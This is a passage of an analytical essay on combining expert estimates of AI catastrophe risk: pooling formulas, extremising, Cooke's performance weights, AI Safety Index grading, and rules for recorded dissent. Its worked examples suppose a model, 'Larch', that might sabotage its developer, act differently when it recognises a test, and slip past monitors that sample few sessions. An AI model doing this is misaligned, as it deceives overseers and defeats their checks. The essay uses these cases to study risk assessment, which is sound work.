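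This problem comes from keeping the weights equal, not from the mean itself. The assessor who said 25% thought the worrying test result more probable than the others did, so her estimate should now get more weight. The coordinator gets 28.4% both ways if she raises that weight accordingly. The geometric mean doesn't require adjusting the weights, but it treats a very low estimate as if strong evidence lay behind it. Few people can say why they chose 0.001% over 0.1%, and for rare events that difference can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

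SaferAI uses an equally weighted linear pool for its models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. It runs each model many times with randomly drawn values. Murray and colleagues explain that each run picks one expert with equal probability and takes every value from that expert's estimates, because values from different experts might contradict each other. The final distribution is therefore a mixture of the experts' full sets of estimates. For the simulated experts, SaferAI takes the plain mean of five estimates.

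This choice affects the claims SaferAI hopes to make. One example is that if an AI model scores above a certain level on a benchmark, there is 90% confidence that expected annual damage would exceed $1 billion. If one of five experts is sure that the damage would stay below $1 billion, at most 80% of the runs can exceed it, and nobody can make the claim. That seems reasonable if the coordinator has no grounds for thinking the dissenter wrong. A more serious limitation is that the experts' ranges describe their uncertainty about average values and leave out rare extreme cases, which no pooling formula can add back. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this probably understates the total risk where a few enormous incidents cause most of the damage.

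### Extremising

Averaging can also leave a group less sure than its combined knowledge justifies. Suppose two assessors start at 50%, and each finds a different piece of evidence that lowers her estimate to 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Their average is 10% by any of the three formulas. But someone who had both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds and get 1 to 81, or 1.2%.

Extremising corrects for this. The coordinator raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, which pushes the estimate further from 50%. In the example, a power of 2 gives the right answer. In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) justify it partly by this argument about scattered information. They add that random errors tend to pull estimates towards the middle, because someone whose true opinion is 98% has more room to err downwards than upwards.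 Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested a formula of this kind in *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model*, with over 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical events, and found that it did better than several widely used alternatives.

Extremising assumes that the assessors know different things. If they have all read the same test results, their agreement is worth much less, because the coordinator would be counting those results several times. Extremising also assumes that everyone started from the same probability, which the usual formula sets at 50%. That may be fair when predicting who will win an election, but it is a strange starting point for a catastrophe that has never happened.

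For the panel with estimates of 0.1%, 2% and 25%, this assumption matters far more than the choice between mean and median. Suppose all three began at 50% and found separate evidence. Someone who had all of that evidence would multiply the three odds together and put the chance at about 1 in 147,000. Suppose instead that they all began at 0.1%. The assessor who still says 0.1% has learnt nothing, while the other two have found evidence that multiplied their odds by about 20 and 333. Someone who had both pieces of evidence would put the chance at about 87%.

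Both calculations are correct given their assumptions. Forecasters can choose the power for extremising by checking which value worked best on hundreds of past questions. Nobody has a similar set of AI catastrophes, so if a coordinator extremises estimates of the probability of one, the result depends mostly on her own assumptions.

### Weights from a test: Cooke's classical model

Equal weights give a careless expert as much influence as a careful one. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, proposed in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) that coordinators test the experts and weight them by their results. Analysts have used his method, the classical model, in nuclear safety, volcanology and the ice-sheet exercise led by Jonathan Bamber.

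The test consists of seed questions, usually about ten, from the experts' field. The coordinator knows the answers, or will know them soon, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three numbers that she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If she judges her uncertainty well, over many questions the true values will fall into the intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

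The calibration score measures how well her results fit that pattern. The coordinator works out the share s of true values in each interval and compares it with the expected share p:

I = Σ s × ln(s/p)

If an expert is perfectly calibrated, 2 × N × I approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, where N is the number of seed questions. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly as this expert by chance. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

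An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, which would be true but useless. Her information score is therefore higher when she concentrates her probability in a narrow part of the range that the whole panel considers possible. The coordinator multiplies each expert's two scores, gives no weight to anyone whose calibration is below a cutoff, and scales the remaining products to add up to 1. The scaled products are then used as the weights in a linear pool.

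In the following invented case, three experts answer ten seed questions and the cutoff is 0.05. The four middle columns count the true values that fell in each interval.

| Expert | Lowest 5% | 5–50% | 50–95% | Highest 5% | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 61% |
| Greg | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.31 | 1.4 | 39% |
| Hana | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 0% |

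For Farah, I is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45), which equals 0.075. Multiplying by 20 gives 1.5, and a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least that badly 68% of the time. Farah's two scores multiply to 0.68 and Greg's to 0.44, so she gets 61% of the weight.

Hana gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true values fell outside them, compared with about one in ten expected for 90% ranges. Even without the cutoff, she would get only 0.4% of the weight, because calibration scores can differ by a factor of hundreds, while information scores rarely differ by more than a factor of a few. The method also mildly penalises too much caution. An expert whose ranges caught all ten true values, split evenly around her medians, would score 0.55 for calibration, which is lower than Farah's score.

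Cooke designed the model for quantities with ranges, but a coordinator could apply the same weights to the three probabilities. If Hana said 0.1%, Farah 2% and Greg 25%, the weighted mean would be 11.0%. If instead Farah said 0.1%, Greg 2% and Hana 25%, it would be 0.8%. The experts' answers to ten questions about other matters would therefore determine whether the estimate passes the 5% action level.

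### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Comparing the two kinds of weights on the seed questions is unfair, because the coordinator used those same questions to choose the experts who did well on them. A fair comparison needs cross-validation, in which the analyst calculates weights from some of the seed questions and tests the pooled estimates on the rest.

Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, made this objection in *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method* (2008). He took 14 earlier studies, left out one seed question at a time, and predicted its answer with weights based on the other questions. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of the 14 studies. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in five, so this is weak evidence that performance weights are better.

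Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. If Greg did badly on question 7 and well on everything else, leaving out question 7 raises his weight, so his answer counts for more on the question he got wrong. The effect is strongest when there are few seed questions and one bad answer changes the weights a lot.

Colson and Cooke (2017) tried to reduce this problem in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, using 33 studies from between 2006 and 2015. On the questions used to set the weights, performance weighting did better in all but one study. They then calculated the weights from 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by luck about one time in a thousand.

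Performance weighting scored higher on the product of calibration and information. Its estimates were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration score was only about 75% as high, so the ranges were narrower but somewhat less reliable. An engineer choosing the thickness of a dam wall might accept that trade, since very wide ranges would not help her choose. For someone deciding whether to release a dangerous AI model, a true value far outside the stated range may be the worst possible outcome, and the equally weighted pool could be the better choice even though it scored lower 26 times.

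A second dispute is whether some experts are better than others or just luckier. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2021) tested this in *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting*, with about 530 experts and 580 seed questions. They repeatedly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel. If the differences between experts were only luck, the shuffled panels should vary as much in performance as the real ones. They varied far less, which is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better than their colleagues within one set of questions.

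The same researchers also compared ways of producing a single best guess. Pooling the experts' whole distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result improved accuracy by 46% over averaging their medians. Performance weights raised the improvement to 65%. Most of the gain came from asking for ranges and pooling the full distributions, which any coordinator can do without seed questions.

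Cooke is an author of both favourable studies, which is a reason for some caution, though the results of the shuffling test are hard to dismiss. The larger problem for AI is that all the seed questions had known answers. Experts who did well on some measurable quantities also did well on others from the same field, but neither study tested estimates for events that have never happened.

### Seed questions for AI risk

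SaferAI's experts practise on simple calibration exercises, but the results don't affect their weights. A joint assessment that wanted performance weights would first need seed questions, and good ones do exist for some parts of the problem. For example, a coordinator could ask:

- what share of a set of hacking tasks an unreleased model solved;
- how many hours an outside team needed to break a model's safeguards;
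- how much more novices achieved in a laboratory trial when they had help from a model;
- what share of ransomware victims paid in the last quarter.

Developers could supply questions like these with almost no effort from their many unpublished test results, provided that no assessor had seen the answers. The coordinator would have to be more careful with simulated experts, because a language model's training data may include older answers.

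These questions mostly concern what a model can do and how ordinary criminals behave. Seed questions about what a model would try to do on its own initiative are harder to find. Experts could predict how often it misbehaves in a test, but they often disagree about whether it behaves the same way outside the test. There are no seed questions about how society would cope with a catastrophe larger than any it has experienced.

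Skill on short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones. If two experts make the same short-term predictions, those predictions can't show which of them to trust about the long term. Many specialists and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament made similar short-term predictions, so seed questions would have given them similar weights and left their dispute about extinction unresolved.

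The other reason is that rare events provide little information about who is right. One expert might give each of a hundred separate situations a 0.1% chance of ending in disaster, while another gives each a 2% chance. If no disaster happens, the result favours the first expert by a factor of about seven, because she would have given it a probability of 90% and the second expert 13%. The coordinator would need around 156 such situations without a disaster to favour her by a factor of 20. High estimates are much easier to test. Ten situations without a disaster are enough to favour an expert who says 2% over one who says 25% by a factor of about 14, but only if the situations resemble the event in question.

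Seed questions are still worth asking. An assessor whose 90% ranges miss six answers out of ten is probably too sure of herself on harder questions as well, and the coordinator should tell her so before she gives her final estimates. Performance weights could also be justified for a narrow quantity, such as the success rate of a given type of attack, if the seed questions are about very similar quantities. The case for them is much weaker for the probability of the catastrophe, where I expect a ten-question test would mainly make the result look more precise than it is.

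### How the AI Safety Index averages its grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, pools expert opinions about AI companies twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven reviewers graded nine companies on their safety practices rather than the probability of harm. The Institute still faced the same choice of formula for combining the grades.

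The reviewers read evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, current harms and existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future systems). Each reviewer gave each company one letter grade per domain and decided how much each indicator should count. The Institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the company's overall score. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral last with 0.33, an F.

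This is a linear pool with equal weights, but the reviewers don't have equal influence, because not all of them grade every domain. Each reviewer controls one eighteenth of a company's overall score in a domain with three graders, and one thirty-sixth in a domain with six. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, a domain needed at least three graders to count. The Institute's 2026 description of the method doesn't mention that condition.

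The average also depends on the numerical gaps between grades. Neighbouring grades are usually 0.3 or 0.4 apart, but a D- is worth 0.7 and an F is worth 0, so lowering a grade from D- to F reduces the average by about twice as much as lowering it one step higher up the scale. Giving the six domains equal weight is also a judgement, and it allows a company to make up for poor preparation against catastrophe by being open about its products. In 2026, for example, Anthropic got a D+ for existential safety and a B+ for information sharing.

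Small differences in the averages can look more important than they are. OpenAI scored 2.31 in December 2025 and 2.28 in July 2026. The scorecard and the Future of Life Institute's web page show this as a fall from C+ to C, although the written results in the 2026 edition still list 2.28 as a C+. If five reviewers grade a domain, one reviewer changing a C+ to a C can lower the overall score by 0.01, so three such changes would account for the whole fall. Between the two editions, two reviewers left, one joined, and the Institute added two indicators. A drop of 0.03 is therefore very weak evidence that OpenAI's practices got worse.

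The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential and publishes the averages without any measure of their spread. However, the summer 2025 edition gives domain scores to two decimal places, which reveal some disagreement. For existential safety, OpenAI scored 0.67, Google DeepMind 0.77, Meta 0.33 and xAI 0.23. None of these is the value of a letter grade, so the reviewers can't have been unanimous about any of the four companies.

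With a panel of six, xAI's average of 0.23 can only come from three or six letter grades. If there were three, xAI got one D- and two Fs. OpenAI's average of 0.67 could then come from two Ds and an F (median D), from a D+, a D- and an F (median D-), or from a C and two Fs (median F). The published grade was an F, because 0.67 is just short of the 0.7 needed for a D-. Here too the result could depend on the formula, but readers can't find out whether it did.

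Reviewers disagree partly because they are free to weight the indicators differently. In the summer 2025 edition, one reviewer said they had emphasised who holds power over risk decisions, because understanding a risk matters little if nobody can act on it. The Institute conceded that flexible weighting "may introduce inconsistencies". SaferAI had supplied the analysis for both the Institute's safety framework grades and its own ratings, so the Institute attributed the differences between them to the weights its panel had used. In 2026 the reviewers explicitly counted military work against only Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also dropped earlier bans on military use.

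The reviewers also disagreed in 2026 about how to interpret missing evidence. For companies such as DeepSeek and Mistral, some found "not much to evaluate" on governance, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers there. The lack of reports could mean that a company has a healthy culture or that everyone there is afraid to speak. Averaging the grades hides this disagreement and doesn't show the Institute which interpretation is better.

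Cooke's weights wouldn't help, because a grade has no true value to test it against. Equal weights are a reasonable choice for this kind of panel, but the Institute could also print the highest and lowest grade beside each average without naming anyone. Some domains have only a few graders, so readers might guess who gave which grade. The Institute would have to weigh that risk against the benefit of showing where its experts disagree.

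## Requiring dissenters to state a coherent alternative

When a coordinator averages the assessors' final estimates, the result lies between the lowest and the highest. If she averages each step of their arguments and then combines the averages, the result may fall outside that range. Suppose two assessors estimate the chance that Larch will sabotage its developer, and assume for simplicity that any attempt would succeed. The first thinks Larch is 90% likely to be able to do it and, if able, 10% likely to try. The second gives 10% and 90%. Both arrive at 9%, but averaging each step gives 50% and 50%, which multiply to 25%.

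The coordinator averages the two assessors' answers about ability and their answers about trying, and gets 50% for each. She multiplies these averages to get a risk of 25%. A developer that had promised to delay the release if the risk was above 10% would now delay it, although both assessors put the risk below that level. Using the median or the geometric mean of odds wouldn't help, because both also give 50% for each step.

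Averaging the steps overstates the risk here because the assessor who gave the high answer on ability gave the low answer on trying. It can also understate the risk. If one assessor had said 90% to both questions and the other 10% to both, their conclusions would be 81% and 1%, with a mean of 41%, and averaging the steps would still give 25%. The general relation is:

average of the products = product of the averages + covariance

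The covariance is positive when high answers to one question tend to accompany high answers to the other, and negative when they tend to accompany low ones. It is −0.16 in the first case and +0.16 in the second. The same problem arises, with three steps, when combining the estimates of Ada and Ben, who both put the risk of sabotage at 1% for different reasons. Averaging their figures for each step and multiplying the averages gives 2.8%.

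A careful coordinator can make the figures consistent by keeping 9% as the pooled risk and 50% as the pooled chance that Larch is able, then working backwards to an 18% chance that it would try if able. SaferAI's practice of drawing all the values in a run from the same expert has a similar effect. However, no assessor gave the 18% figure, so none can defend it or say what evidence supports it. The first assessor would want the developer to study Larch's behaviour, and the second would want the developer to watch for new abilities, but a developer that sees only 50% and 18% won't learn about either recommendation.

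The other approach keeps each assessor's chain of reasoning whole. Anyone who rejects the report's conclusion has to state a coherent alternative, which means a conclusion, premises and a reading of the evidence of her own that fit together.

### Majorities that contradict each other

The same problem arises when assessors vote yes or no. Suppose three of them agree that Larch is dangerous if and only if it is both capable of sabotage and inclined to it.

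| | Capable? | Inclined? | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivo | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jana | Yes | No | No |
| Karl | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each assessor is consistent, but different majorities hold that Larch is capable, that it is inclined, and that it isn't dangerous. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts, where judges can vote on each element of a case or on the verdict.

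Majority voting isn't the only procedure with this problem. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that no procedure can meet all of the following conditions when two or more people judge two premises and their conjunction:

- it works for every combination of consistent opinions that the assessors might hold (universal domain);
- it gives the same result if the assessors swap opinions with one another (anonymity);
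- it decides each statement only from the votes on that statement, and by the same standard for every statement (systematicity);
- its verdicts cover every statement, don't contradict each other, and include whatever follows from them.

The proof for three assessors is short. Anonymity and systematicity mean that the verdict on a statement can depend only on how many people accept it. In the table, "capable", "inclined" and "not dangerous" have two votes each, so the procedure must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them all is a contradiction. Rejecting them all is also a contradiction, because the verdict would then be that Larch is dangerous but not capable.

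Each of the coordinator's options therefore has a drawback. If she takes votes only on the premises and derives the conclusion from them, she has to report that Larch is dangerous, although two of the three assessors disagree. If she takes a vote only on the conclusion, she has to report that Larch is safe without any agreed reasons. If she requires unanimity, she has no verdict to report. As with the pooling formulas, she should commit to a method before she sees the votes.

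Another way to get a consistent report is to give up anonymity and adopt the complete view of the assessor with the best reasons. A coordinator does this when she arbitrates, but she needs complete views to choose from. An assessor who ticks "not dangerous" and adds nothing has given her only a vote, which she can't adopt as a complete view. The theorem shows that consistent assessors can still produce an inconsistent report. It doesn't prove that dissenters must give a full account, since voting on the premises also produces a consistent report.

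### What a dissent has to contain

Suppose the draft report puts the chance that Larch commits serious sabotage within a year below 1%. It cites 5,000 test scenarios without an attempt and three months of use inside the company without an incident. One assessor disagrees. A complete dissent from her would have four parts:

- **Conclusion.** The chance is about 5%.
- **Premises.** Larch is 50% likely to be able to do it, 20% likely to try if able, and 50% likely to get past the safeguards if it tries.
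- **Reading of the main evidence.** In 400 of the scenarios, Larch's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, so its clean record says little about how it behaves elsewhere. The company's monitors read only a tenth of the internal sessions, so they could have missed an incident.
- **What would change her mind.** If Larch also made no attempt in realistic scenarios that it didn't recognise as tests, she would lower the 20% to 2% and her conclusion to 0.5%.

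The coordinator can see from the dissenter's conclusion whether the dispute affects the developer's decision. If the developer's action level is 10%, it doesn't yet. The premises show where the disagreement lies, which may be in only one of the three steps. The dissenter's reading of the evidence has to cover the evidence that favours the majority, because anyone can build a case from the facts that suit them. The developer can learn from the last part which test to run next.

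The coordinator can then check that the parts fit. Here the probabilities of the premises do multiply to 5%. If the assessor had argued that Larch is too weak to plan sabotage but clever enough to fool every test, she would have to explain how both could be true. A false theory can easily be coherent, though, so the coordinator decides separately whether to accept a coherent dissent. A detailed story may also seem more convincing than it should. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often judge a detailed description more probable than a vaguer one that includes it, although added detail can never make a description more probable.

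An assessor may also accept the conclusion but reject the argument for it. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about automated research, but found the company's evidence inadequate and relied on other evidence. A rule that counted only rival conclusions as dissent would exclude METR's objection, even though it matters a great deal for assessing the next model, when the other evidence may be missing.

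None of the AI procedures described below asks dissenters for all four parts.

### The International AI Safety Report

Among the AI panels, the one behind the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) has the most explicit rule for handling disagreement, set out in the report's principles and procedures. The chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has the final say on the content, including the wording, but he and the secretariat first try to reach consensus within the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by governments and international bodies. The advisers then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

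An adviser who uses this option doesn't have to give reasons, discuss the evidence or say what the report should have concluded. By contrast, when experts at large disagree, the procedures say that the report should explain where and why. Only advisers have the option, and the scientists who write the chapters have no similar right, although they probably know the evidence best.

Bengio's interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (May 2024) has an appendix of differing views with two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland. In the first, he objected that the tone was too negative and could make policymakers think the outlook was bleak whatever they did. In the second, he asked for later editions to cover the effects of generative AI on education, information and democracy, and called the absence of human rights assessments a significant omission. He did not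 dispute a finding about how likely a harm is in either entry.

The experts did have such disputes. They wrote in the same report that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", and that there was no consensus on how likely the worst outcomes were or when they might occur. Some expected progress to slow down, while others thought extremely rapid progress possible or likely. The main text describes these camps without naming their members, and the appendix deals with tone and coverage rather than these disputes.

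Still, Seoighe seems to have got an omission fixed without needing a rival theory of AI risk. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’*, he said that Ireland had objected to the treatment of fundamental rights in earlier drafts and that the team addressed this in later versions.

The full report of January 2025 followed the same procedures, according to the UK government (2025). The government updated its page on the *International AI Safety Report* in July 2025, with a second edition on the way, and listed only one change, to the names of the advisers. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), has no section of differing views in its table of contents. The writers considered their reviewers' comments and incorporated them "where appropriate". Perhaps they resolved every serious objection, or perhaps the advisers whose objections were rejected didn't think it was worth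 adding a note at the back.

### The UN panel

The UN's scientific panel on AI has a mandate to document disagreement but no published rule for doing so. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), covers the election of co-chairs, working groups and conflicts of interest, but has no rules on how the 40 members should reach a conclusion or what a member who disagrees may do. The United Nations states that the panel's findings are not subject to its review or approval, so the members are free from that source of pressure.

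The panel's first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), instead carries a disclaimer that describes the content as a "broad consensus" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". An earlier UN advisory body used nearly the same words in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), but called its agreement a "majority consensus".

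Such a disclaimer protects the members but doesn't inform the reader, because it would be equally true if each of the 40 rejected a different minor sentence or if 15 rejected the same central finding. It also lets any member disown any finding later without having had to give a reason at the time.

In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum (who had served on the earlier advisory body) and colleagues (2026) criticised the panel for smoothing over its disagreements. They want it to publish a threshold for consensus and a method for handling minority positions, and to present competing views with the basis for each. This comes close to asking for coherent alternatives, though they put the duty on the panel as a whole rather than on the dissenting member.

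*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested explicit rules before the General Assembly settled the panel's design. A committee of experts would draft the annual report by consensus and include "all credible positions on an issue". A council of 40 member states would then review it. Any state could add a footnote of dissent, and the council could change the wording if two thirds of its members agreed. The General Assembly chose a simpler structure without such a council.

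The footnotes would have done little harm, but the amendments could have produced the discursive dilemma. Suppose the experts write that a system is able to cause a disaster, that it would try, that the safeguards would fail, and that it is therefore dangerous. Of 40 states, ten accept all of this, ten reject only the first premise, ten reject only the second, and ten reject only the third. Each premise then has the support of 30 states and stays in the text. But 30 states also think the system isn't dangerous, which is more than the two-thirds needed to amend the conclusion. The report would then contain three premises and the denial of what follows from them, although every state had voted consistently. Morse and colleagues wanted the two-thirds rule to stop a few governments from blocking a report, and it would do that. To prevent this contradiction as well, it would need a further rule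 that anyone who amends a conclusion must also amend the premises.

### The EU's panel and the IPCC

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets up a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the officials who enforce the rules on general-purpose AI. The panel can send them a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. The panel must give its reasons and describe the relevant facts in the alert, but the Act contains no rule for a member who disagrees with her colleagues about one. It leaves the panel's detailed procedures to the European Commission.

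To issue an alert, the panel needs a suspicion supported by facts and reasons. It doesn't have to estimate the risk or explain everything the developer has observed. That is sensible for a warning because officials can investigate further, whereas a member who dissents in a final report may have no later chance to explain. In its comments on rules for the panel, the Future of Life Institute supported publishing the attendance, minutes and conclusions of hearings within two weeks. Minutes might show that members disagreed, but they don't replace a written position.

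The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has the most demanding rule of the four. Its procedures require lead authors to record views that they can't reconcile with the consensus, provided those views are scientifically or technically valid. The authors should also identify competing views that have significant scientific support, along with the arguments for them. But the authors have to write up the opposing case themselves, often from published papers, and its supporters don't have to say what would change their minds.

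Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line and try to reach consensus. If they fail, the procedures require them to explain their differing views, which are recorded on request. Scientific differences go into the scientific document and differences over policy or procedure into the record of the meeting. The AI panels could easily adopt the same separation, so that Seoighe's complaint about tone would be recorded separately from a dispute over the probability of a catastrophe.

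### Dissent inside AI companies

Developers' safety frameworks mostly treat internal dissent as a matter of reporting misconduct. Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff could anonymously report possible breaches. The company also asked internal teams for comments on its capability and safeguards reports before the chief executive and a designated officer made the decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal advisory group reviewed the evidence and made a recommendation, which leadership could accept or reject. Employees could raise concerns about violations of the framework or how the company applied it.

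A channel for reporting breaches is valuable, but it doesn't fit an engineer who thinks everyone followed the rules yet misread the test results. Neither framework gave her the right to have her dissenting view attached to the report or specified what it should contain. The request for comments came closer to covering her case, but the decision-makers didn't have to publish or answer her comments.

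Anthropic has gone further in practice. Along with the pilot report on sabotage by Bowman and colleagues, it published a review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job is to look for weaknesses in the company's safety arguments. A team with that job can write a full dissent more easily than a lone engineer, who has to find time outside her normal work and risk annoying her manager.

### Iraq's aluminium tubes

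Intelligence agencies have more experience with formal dissent. In October 2002, the American agencies produced a joint National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons, shortly before Congress voted on whether to authorise a war. Most of them judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. They relied largely on Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they believed were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Two departments disagreed in different ways.

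| | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme? |
|---|---|---|
| Most agencies | Yes | Yes |
| Department of Energy | Probably not | Yes |
| State Department | No | The evidence was inadequate |

The Department of Energy, whose specialists knew the most about centrifuges, rejected the main premise but accepted the conclusion on other grounds. The State Department's intelligence bureau also rejected the premise and reassessed the case without it. The bureau accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons and that Iraq was making at least a limited effort to keep and acquire relevant capabilities, but judged that the activities detected did not "add up to a compelling case" for an integrated programme.

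The bureau gave its view in its own passage of the estimate. It called the tubes central to the majority's argument, but accepted the Energy specialists' judgement that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and thought they were most likely for artillery rockets. It pointed to the very large quantities Iraq wanted, the way the Iraqis had tested the tubes, and how little they had done to hide the purchases. It declined to predict when Iraq could have a bomb because it didn't see a weapons programme under way.

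This dissent states a conclusion, gives premises and interprets the main evidence, including what the majority relied on most. The bureau didn't list what would change its mind, but its reasons suggest that tubes designed to suit centrifuges, or a serious attempt to conceal the orders, might have done so. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found no concerted effort to restart the nuclear programme after 1991. A Senate committee concluded in 2004 that the intelligence available at the time of the dissent had indicated the tubes were for rockets.

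This example is limited evidence for requiring dissenters to state an alternative, because people remember the bureau's dissent for being right, and nobody has counted the well-argued dissents that turned out to be wrong. The bureau also went along with the majority's mistaken judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and its dissent didn't change the estimate's main conclusion or prevent the war. But the form of the dissent had one clear benefit. Because the bureau had said which premise it rejected and why, investigators could later check that premise and find out where the majority had gone wrong, which would have been much harder if the bureau had only recorded that it disagreed.

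### Experts who find a flaw but have no theory

The rule can exclude valid objections. Suppose a statistician discovers that the software crashed in 1,500 of Larch's 5,000 test scenarios, and that the test counted every crash as good behaviour. She doesn't know how Larch would have behaved in those scenarios and has no estimate of the risk. A coordinator who admits only complete alternatives can leave her finding out of the report, even though the error exists whether or not she has an alternative.

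The rule also favours people with time and staff. An outside reviewer who has a week to read a risk report can't develop a complete alternative to it, and may not have seen the evidence needed for one. If coordinators insisted on numbers for every step, most of the complete positions would come from the developer.

Dissent can be useful even when the dissenter is wrong. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 groups of three people a hiring problem with four candidates and divided the information so that nobody could identify the best candidate alone. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups whose members began with different favourites did better, even when all the favourites were wrong, partly because they discussed the problem more intensively. Assessing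 a frontier model is much harder than choosing among four candidates with a known right answer, but the result is still a good reason to let people speak before they have a finished theory. A coordinator can let anyone object during the discussion and apply the four-part requirement only to dissents from the final report.

She should also treat corrections separately from dissents. Whoever submits a correction only has to show where the error is and prove that it is one. The people who wrote the report then have to fix it and show that their conclusion still holds. It might, since 3,500 clean scenarios are still a fair amount of evidence. The statistician has to write a dissent only if she thinks the conclusion no longer holds.

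Even then she doesn't need a rival estimate, because "the evidence does not support this conclusion" can be a complete position. She concludes that nobody has shown the risk to be below 1%, because that figure depends on tests that can't distinguish a crash from restraint. She also has to account for the three months without an incident. A quiet quarter would be 98.7% likely if the annual risk were 5% and 99.9% likely if it were 0.5%, so it hardly helps to decide between them. She would change her mind if the developer fixed the software, ran the tests again and got the same clean result. The State Department took the same kind of position on the timetable for an Iraqi nuclear bomb, and its position was more accurate than the majority's date.

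A coordinator who accepts such a position has to keep it out of the pool. If pressed for numbers, the statistician may say 50% for each of the three steps because she doesn't know. Multiplying them gives 12.5%, which looks like a serious warning but only reflects her lack of information.

This kind of position is easy to abuse because calling evidence inadequate takes little effort. A company that wants to release a model and an opponent of the release can both use it to dismiss any evidence they dislike. The best protection is to ask the dissenter what would change her mind. If she can describe a feasible test that would satisfy her, she is judging the evidence. If only a catastrophe or a century without one would persuade her, the coordinator can reasonably give her objection less space.

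The dissenter also has to say which claim lacks support. "Nobody has shown that the risk is low" and "nobody has shown that the risk is high" can both be true of the same model, but they have opposite effects on a decision. The first is a reason to wait if the developer has promised to release Larch only after showing that it is safe. The second lets the release go ahead if the developer will hold Larch back only after someone shows that it is dangerous. An assessor who writes only that the evidence is inconclusive leaves the decision to whoever chose between these two rules.

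## How a coordinator decides between positions

Once the assessors have stated their positions and reasons, the coordinator can decide between the positions instead of pooling the assessors' figures. The most developed procedure for this comes from earthquake safety at American nuclear plants. It is called SSHAC, after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, whose seven members designed it in the 1990s after two large studies of the same region gave conflicting results.

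### Two earthquake studies that disagreed

A seismic hazard study estimates the chance that the ground at a site will shake harder than a given amount in a year. Large earthquakes are rare in the eastern United States, so scientists have few records and must rely heavily on expert judgement. In the late 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory studied 69 nuclear plant sites for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) did a similar study, funded by power companies.

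The medians of the two studies were fairly consistent, but their means and ranges were far apart. The US Department of Energy (DOE, 1992) noted that Livermore had used more ground motion models than EPRI, based on a wider range of opinions, and had weighted them very differently. The two teams had also questioned their experts differently.

One expert's model dominated the upper end of Livermore's results. The expert had built it for the east using western data, and other specialists doubted its assumptions and its fit with eastern recordings. Livermore's mean generally lay above the 85th percentile of its own distribution. A single high estimate can raise a mean well above most of the others. If five hypothetical experts put the yearly chance of a certain level of shaking at 1, 1, 2, 2 and 50 in 100,000, the mean is 11.2 in 100,000, and the fifth expert's estimate accounts for 89% of it.

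*An Interim Recommendation for DOE Use of the LLNL and EPRI Hazard* proposed a quick fix that combined the two studies mainly through their medians and then adjusted for uncertainty, but it did not resolve whether the outlier was right.

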